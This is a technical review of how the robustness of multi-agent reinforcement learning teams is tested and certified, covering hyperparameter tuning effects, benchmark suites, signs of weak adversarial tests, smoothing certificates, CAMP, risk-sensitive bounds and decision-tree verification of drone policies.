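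A tester should still examine each target separately. Even a correlation of 0.5 between two kinds of corruption leaves three quarters of the variation in one unexplained by the other, so a good score under corrupted observations is weak evidence of a good score under corrupted actions. Direct results, such as those with Wolfpack, are a stronger reason to vary the scope than this analysis. But a tester with little time can use the result of one test to help decide whether to run the next. For example, a team that fails badly under mild observation noise is a poor candidate for a time-consuming action test.

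Some of the environment parameters that Li, Mao and colleagues vary are part of the reward, such as the penalty for a quadrotor collision or the reward for rotating an object. If the evaluation uses the altered reward, a team's score can change although its behaviour stays the same. Each environment score is also the worst of 50 episodes, so it partly reflects an unlucky start.

The budget for a learned attack on one agent's actions is also unclear. The main text gives the attacker 20% of the control, but in the appendix the agent follows the learned policy with probability 1. Anyone reproducing the result would need to check the code.

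### How much does tuning help?

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting affected performance more than changing the algorithm. When Li, Mao and colleagues chose the best settings for each task, clean performance rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. For single settings, they measured the change as a percentage of the reward that the default team gained through training. If the combined figures use the same scale, a team that earned 20 before training and 100 with the default settings would earn about 128 after a gain of 34.78%.

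The reported gains look larger than they are because the best settings were picked using the same scores. Suppose all 34 variants were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best variant would still typically score about 10 points above the mean of the others. A tester can remove this bias by choosing the settings on some seeds and measuring the gain on others.

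The same settings also made teams trained with ERNIE, which penalises abrupt changes in a policy, 65.83% more robust. This is better evidence because Li, Mao and colleagues had not used ERNIE's scores to choose the settings, although the tasks and attacks were the same. The result also means that a new robust method needs to be compared with a well-tuned baseline, since a 20% advantage over default MAPPO might disappear if someone tuned MAPPO.

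Early stopping in this study means saving the version of a team with the highest sum of clean performance, robustness and resilience during training, instead of the last version. The default runs do not use this rule, but Li, Mao and colleagues recommend it for all teams. It raised robustness by 13.62% on average, and clean performance and resilience by less than 3% each. The saved version cannot have a lower sum than the last one on the scores used to select it, so early stopping would appear to help even if the differences between versions were only noise. A designer can reasonably select a team this way, but the final test then needs new episodes and newly trained adversaries.

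Their other advice depends on which settings a designer combines. After changing settings one at a time, they used regression to estimate how much each contributed to the best combinations. A weight of 1 means a setting contributed its full individual effect, and a negative weight means it made the combination worse. In the table, PopArt rescales the critic's targets, GAE estimates how much better an action was than expected, and leaky ReLU is an activation function in the network.

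| Setting | Average effect alone | Weight in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt off | Helped | 2.05 |
| Higher learning rate for the critic | Helped | 0.78 |
| Same network for all agents | Harmed | 0.89 |
| Leaky ReLU | Helped | −0.24 |
| GAE off | Helped | −0.57 |

Li, Mao and colleagues still recommend leaky ReLU and turning GAE off, despite their negative weights. The positive weight for a shared network comes from the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. On a simulated cheetah whose joints are separate agents, turning GAE off reduced the clean return from 19,273 to 6,629. These settings are candidates to try, starting with the higher critic learning rate because it helped both alone and in combination.

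### Benchmark suites

The code from this study is a practical starting point for testing a team. A tester who only wants to evaluate trained policies has to supply three functions to load the weights, reset the agents and return their action probabilities. The code supports StarCraft, particle worlds and other common environments.

*Robust Gymnasium*, by Gu and colleagues, has more than 60 tasks, including 12 for teams, each of which divides a simulated robot's body among several agents. The main team experiment covers only one of these, a cheetah controlled by two agents, and applies disruptions during both training and testing. MAPPO and a version of it without a central critic both lost reward as the disruptions grew. This experiment doesn't show how a team trained without disruptions copes when they first appear in testing, although the suite supports that test too. In the suite's single-agent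 experiments, performance fell faster when the noise appeared only after training.

Testers of teams could copy designs from newer single-agent suites. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, froze policies from 20 algorithms and ran them on the same 220 perturbations, with five training seeds and 20 paired episodes per condition. Robust methods did better than standard ones at every level of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. The disruption a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. For example, one method designed for false observations led under altered actions as well.

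Chen and colleagues also combined disruptions, and two of the strongest methods then fell below half of their clean scores, worse than under any single disruption. Delays alone cut a walking robot's score by about two thirds. The study by Li, Mao and colleagues tests 13 kinds of corruption but no delays or combinations, so a team that passes all 13 could still fail when sensor readings are both noisy and late.

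*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, instead applies one perturbation at a time, at three levels of severity. It keeps the task, random seed and success criterion the same, so a tester can trace a failure to its cause. The tester could then combine the perturbations that did the most harm. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) reports that systems with similar success rates on simulated household tasks differed in how well they recovered from disturbances.

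Tests of robust teams still vary from paper to paper. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests teams against random noise, random actions, ROMANCE's attackers and Wolfpack. It also attacks observations with the fast gradient sign method, the same kind of one-step attack that left Lin and colleagues' team with 28.7% of its wins.

### Signs of a weak test

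Several signs suggest that a published score is well above a team's worst-case value:

- The adversary was still improving when its training ended, or the paper does not show its progress. If doubling the training time lowers the team's score, the first result was too optimistic.
- A gradient attack does no more harm than random noise, or a larger budget does less harm than a smaller one.
- All teams face an adversary trained against only one of them. Li, Guo and colleagues avoid this with a grid that tests every method against attackers trained on each of the others as well as on itself.
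- The attacks in the final test also helped to choose the training settings or the saved version of the team.
- The new method has carefully tuned settings, while its competitors use the defaults.
- The paper gives only an average over attacks or victims, with no result for the worst attack or the most vulnerable agent.
- The number of episodes is too small for the claim. Even if a team loses all of 100 battles, its true win rate could be as high as 3%.
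- The task cannot distinguish between teams, either because one faulty agent always ruins it or because one working agent can complete it alone.

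## Comparing certificates with performance on realistic tasks

The largest radius that Mu and colleagues certify for a team is 0.038, excluding one apparent misprint. Li, Mao and colleagues test teams with observation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The actual gap can be much wider, because the radius and the budgets may use different norms.

### Putting the numbers on one scale

The certified radius of 0.038 is an ℓ₂ limit on the total change to each agent's observation at one step. If the observation has n entries and all change equally, each can change by up to 0.038/√n, which is 0.0038 for n = 100. Li, Mao and colleagues give no norm in their list of test conditions. Gradient attacks usually have an ℓ∞ limit, and with a limit of 0.1 such an attack can change all 100 entries by 0.1 each, for an ℓ₂ length of 1.0, which is 26 times the certified radius. If the budget is an ℓ₂ limit instead, the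 attack is only 2.6 times as long as the radius. The budget of 0.2 is harder to compare because it applies to one corrupted agent, while the team's radius allows a change to every agent's observation at once.

Both numbers also depend on how the designer scales the inputs. A tolerance of 3.8 centimetres in the corridor is a radius of 0.038 if the network receives positions in metres, but 0.0038 if the designer first divides them by the corridor's length. Grid games and power grids have no common unit, so the factor of 26 is only illustrative.

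More smoothing noise would not easily close this gap. Certifying a change of length 1.0 from 10,000 noisy copies requires a σ of at least 0.30 even if every copy leads to the same action, and about 0.78 if 90% of them do. Noise of that size would hide most of the information in entries that range from 0 to 1.

The tasks differ as much as the budgets. The table also includes *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), which verifies simplified copies of a team's policies, and CAMP, a single-agent method from *CAMP in the Odyssey*.

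| Study | Kind of result | Agents | Steps per episode | Tasks | Observation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Certificate | 2 and 4 | – | Two grid games | ℓ₂, up to 0.038 per agent and step |
| CAMP | Certificate | 1 | Up to 200 in Cartpole | Balancing, driving, Atari games | ℓ₂, one budget per episode |
| Farooq and Iqbal | Verified copy | 3, 5 and 7 | Up to 200 | Drones on a 20 × 20 grid | None |
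| Ahmed | Test | 4 | Up to 64 | Path-finding on an 8 × 8 grid | Up to 0.30 per entry |
| Li, Mao and colleagues | Test | 2 to at least 25 | About 80 to 1,600 | Robot hands, quadrotors, traffic, voltage control | 0.1 for all agents, 0.2 for one |

### Faults that are not small errors

A certified radius describes a small error in a reading that is otherwise current and complete, but many sensor faults make readings late or incomplete. If robot A moves at one metre per second, a reading that arrives 0.3 seconds late is wrong by 30 centimetres, which is enough to send B to the wrong landmark. If C's position sensor reports 0 whenever it loses its signal, C appears to be nine metres from its actual position. In Ahmed's path-finding task, an obstruction that hides one neighbouring agent changes an entry from 1 to 0. The length of this change is 1, about seven times the average certified radius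 of his best policy.

Other guarantees fit some of these faults better. A delay causes a bounded error if the designer knows how fast the readings can change, although the bound may be large. For example, if 100 entries can each change by 0.01 per step, a delay of one step can produce a change of length 0.1. An ℓ₀ limit is more suitable for lost readings because it restricts how many entries are altered, regardless of how far each one moves. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* covers this case for a single agent. An agent with several independent sensors could also vote over small subsets of them, as AME does with messages. If a sensor reports that a reading is missing, the agent can treat it as unknown instead of trusting a false value, and the designer can train for that directly.

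### Long episodes

In the tasks that Li, Mao and colleagues use, a budget for the whole episode allows very little change to each observation. Suppose a certificate allows a total ℓ₂ change of 1.0, and the attacker spreads it evenly over all observations. Each observation can then change by an ℓ₂ distance of 0.018 with two quadrotors and 1,600 steps, or 0.006 with 25 traffic lights and 1,000 steps.

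A radius for each step avoids this, but the team's radius is the smallest over all agents and steps, so it shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose one decision in 1,000 lies so close to a boundary that its radius is almost zero. Four agents have a 33% chance of making at least one such decision over 100 steps. For 25 agents over 1,000 steps, it is practically certain.

Mu and colleagues' tree search follows more than one action when a decision is uncertain, which soon becomes impossible as uncertain decisions accumulate. If 1% of 25,000 decisions are uncertain and each leads to two possible actions, the search has 2²⁵⁰ paths, or about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵.

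### Poor actions and slow decisions

A stable team may still perform badly, as the QMIX team does on Switch, so a radius is useful only alongside the certified reward and the clean reward of the unsmoothed team. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that training assumes every agent picks its best action, which makes the certified teams' learned values unreliable when some agents act badly. Those are the situations in which a tester most needs to know how much a changed action would lower the reward.

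How quickly an agent can make decisions depends on which certificate the designer uses. Mu and colleagues' method runs the policy network on 10,000 noisy copies of the observation for every decision. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and five actions needs about 30,000 multiplications per copy, or 300 million per decision. A graphics card can do this many times a second, but the small processor on a cheap drone may be too slow. CAMP instead uses 10,000 episodes, which the tester runs once, before deployment. The deployed agent adds noise to its observation and runs the network once per step.

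An agent that votes can also use fewer copies when the result is clear. With 100 copies, it will almost never miss an action that has 90% of the votes. If the leading action has only 62%, the agent picks the wrong one a little under 1% of the time. It could start with 100 copies and draw more when the vote is close, as long as the statistical test accounts for the extra draw.

### What noise costs and how CAMP reduces it

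Smoothing cost Ahmed's path-finding teams about a third of their clean success. Single agents have the same problem, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* describes the certified return of a noisy agent as significantly lower than the return the same agent earns without noise. CAMP tries to recover some of this loss by making the agent's choices clearer during training:

1. Train a reference network by ordinary Q-learning on noisy observations.
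2. Train a primary network to imitate the reference network's preferences among actions.
3. Where the reference network supports the primary network's first choice, add a loss if the gap between the primary network's two highest Q values is too small.
4. Run the primary network for 10,000 noisy episodes and compute the certificate of Kumar and colleagues from the returns.

The second network is necessary because adding the gap loss directly to Q-learning led to overestimated Q values.

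CAMP's clearest gain was in Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps. With five frames per observation and σ = 0.4, its certified return was twice that of an agent trained on noise alone, for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains were smaller in the Atari games, whose observations are images. CAMP took about twice as long to train in five of the six tasks, including Cartpole with five frames, where training time rose from 0.42 to 0.93 GPU hours.

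*CAMP in the Odyssey* also reports returns for agents trained without noise. With one frame per observation, CAMP earned 200.00 and the comparison agent 199.94. With five frames, CAMP earned 195.81 and the comparison agent 199.50. CAMP's extra loss term therefore does little harm by itself. These figures do not measure how much noise lowers returns, because neither agent trained on noisy observations.

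The certificate in step 4 bounds the noisy agent's expected return no matter how the designer trained the network. It is less certain that wider gaps improve the certificate, because the theorem behind the gap loss concerns an agent that averages its Q values over many noisy copies, whereas the certified agent acts on a single copy. Over 10,000 runs of Cartpole, the smallest gap was 0 for the comparison agents and at most 0.0002 for CAMP, although Q values in this task can reach about 87. CAMP agents still met near ties, so the improvement probably comes from more typical decisions.

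No team results exist for CAMP, and some of its benefits may not carry over. Under VDN or QMIX, an agent's own Q values don't necessarily show how much the team would lose if the agent changed its action. Widening the gap between those values could also disrupt coordination. In the corridor, A and B must swap landmarks at the same relative position. If CAMP's extra training loss shifts A's switching point but not B's, both robots will choose the same landmark whenever their relative position is between the two points.

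Noise also harms a team in more ways than it harms a single agent. If it independently makes each of 25 agents take a wrong action in 1% of steps, at least one agent makes a mistake in 22% of steps, and the others must respond to it while their own observations are noisy. A designer would need to measure the team's clean return at each noise level before relying on the single-agent gains.

### Why certify a small region at all

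Tests can't rule out a stronger attack than the ones tried. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a StarCraft team won some battles under a one-step attack but none under a stronger one. A valid certificate covers every attack within its limits, including those nobody has tried.

A certificate and an attack together also give lower and upper bounds on the worst-case reward. For the VDN team on Switch at σ = 0.06, the certified reward is 14.4 and the reward under PGD is 19.4. If the certificate is valid, the true worst case lies between them. A better proof or a better attack could narrow this range. An attack that pushed the reward below 14.4 would reveal a mistake in the proof, the statistics or the code.

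Small certified radii are enough to cover some ordinary errors. Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that each of 100 readings is accurate to within 0.002. The combined error has a Euclidean length of at most 0.02, which is within a certified radius of 0.038. The designer can rely on the certificate for calibration errors and spend the testing time on delays, lost signals and hijacked agents.

### Certificates that give more weight to bad episodes

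An average return can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* therefore certifies the exponential utility of the return X:

(1/β) ln E[ exp(βX) ], with β below 0

For small β, the utility is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance, so unpredictable returns reduce it when β is negative. At β = −0.4, an agent that always earns 5 has a utility of 5, while one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a utility of 1.7.

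In the earlier example of an agent that earns 0, 5 or 10, an attack with B = σ could lower the average from 9.45 to about 7.6. At β = −0.4, the utility falls further, from 8.1 to 4.9, because the attack makes complete failures up to nine times as common.

The paper replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set that is easier to search, containing every distribution of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one. A convex optimisation with two variables gives a lower bound on the utility, which the tester estimates from simulated episodes at 99% confidence. The guarantee applies to a single agent that acts on noisy observations.

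The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. This assumption is safe under an ℓ₂ limit, because Kumar and colleagues proved that no adversary can do better by spreading its budget across steps. It is also safe under an ℓ₁ limit, because every attack within that limit is within the same ℓ₂ limit. But the paper claims that its method works for every ℓₚ norm with finite p, and the assumption fails when p is above 2. For example, under an ℓ₄ limit of 1, an attacker that can change one number at each of 200 steps can shift every number by 0.27. The ℓ₂ length of this attack is about 3.8, compared with 1 if the attacker changes only the first number. This problem does not affect the experiments, which use only ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ limits. However, the printed pseudocode applies the exponential at every step instead of once to the total return, which matters for anyone reproducing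 them.

Cautious training usually raised the certified bound, particularly for large budgets. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the bound improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and dropped at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from a machine maintenance task, where repairing a worn machine costs 2 and repairing a broken one costs 5. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear is less likely to make it wait too long, but an overly cautious agent pays for unnecessary repairs.

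This result comes from trained examples, not from a theorem about caution. In a team, the useful amount of caution would also depend on the partners. If one robot gives way at every doubtful reading, the others may be able to plan around it, but if every robot does, the corridor may stay empty.

### Verifying a simpler copy

Farooq and Iqbal avoid the neural network altogether. They train drones to capture three targets on a grid while exchanging messages from a fixed set of 128 codes, and then verify decision trees that imitate the drones' policies. Their method has four stages:

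1. Turn each drone's observations and messages into 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target.
2. Train a decision tree for each drone on 100,000 examples of what its network does.
3. Translate the trees into a finite model for PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in such models.
4. Compute the collision probability for each pair of drones, and add these up to bound the probability of any collision.

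With five drones, trees that used the features chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases, compared with 78.2% for trees that used only raw observations. In PRISM, the model satisfied 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The collision bound was 0.3%, below the permitted 1%. The analysis took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

PRISM's results apply to this model, which uses estimates from samples in two places. The model sometimes replaces each tree's action with a random one, at a frequency estimated from held-out examples. While PRISM analyses one pair of drones, the others follow movement patterns estimated from 1,000 episodes. Farooq and Iqbal say that the result is not a proved upper limit for the real team.

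The paper's own figures leave little margin. It puts the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair of drones. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. Added to the estimated 0.41%, this gives 2.09%, although the paper describes the total as well below 1%. For five drones, the same calculation gives 1.1%. The true error could be larger, because 0.08 is only the change the researchers saw when they halved the data.

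They also prove a bound for applying results about the trees to the networks. If tree and network disagree with probability ε at each step, an event's probability over H steps can differ by at most Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the collision probability is at most 4.2, which rules nothing out, as Farooq and Iqbal point out. To keep the bound below 1%, the trees would have to agree with the networks at more than 99.996% of steps.

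The evidence for the networks therefore comes from simulation. The drones collided in 0.2% of 10,000 episodes, so the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is better evidence about the deployed networks than the tree provides, and it requires neither the tree nor PRISM. The tree is more useful for finding out why drones collide, or for checking a new set of starting positions without distilling the policies again.

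None of this covers false observations, because the model has no attacker. A tester could add one by letting PRISM choose the most harmful observation from an admissible set at each step. This would give a worst-case value for the modelled trees, but the trees could differ more from the networks under attack, because the trees learned from clean episodes.

### The limits of exact verification

Exact verification of the networks themselves is difficult because verifying even a single neural network is NP-hard, as shown in earlier work cited by Farooq and Iqbal, and because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents.

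The attacker's choices can also make the worst case hard to compute, even when the policies are fixed and trivial. Suppose each of n agents goes to the side its sensor shows, an adversary can flip any reading, and the episode lasts one step. Certain pairs of agents are linked, and the team earns 1 for each linked pair that chooses the same side. To find the worst case, a tester must divide the agents into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method computes the worst-case value efficiently for all such teams.

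With 25 agents, the tester can still check all 34 million combinations of readings for one step, but with 100 agents there are about 10³⁰, which is too many. Longer episodes are even harder to check because agents have memory. If each of 25 agents can be in one of four memory states, the team has about 10¹⁵ combinations of memories for every true state.

Special structure in the links between agents can make the problem manageable. If the links form a chain, for example, the tester can work along it one agent at a time, and the computation grows linearly with the number of agents. Traffic lights that mainly affect their neighbours are closer to a chain than a StarCraft team that concentrates its fire on one enemy.
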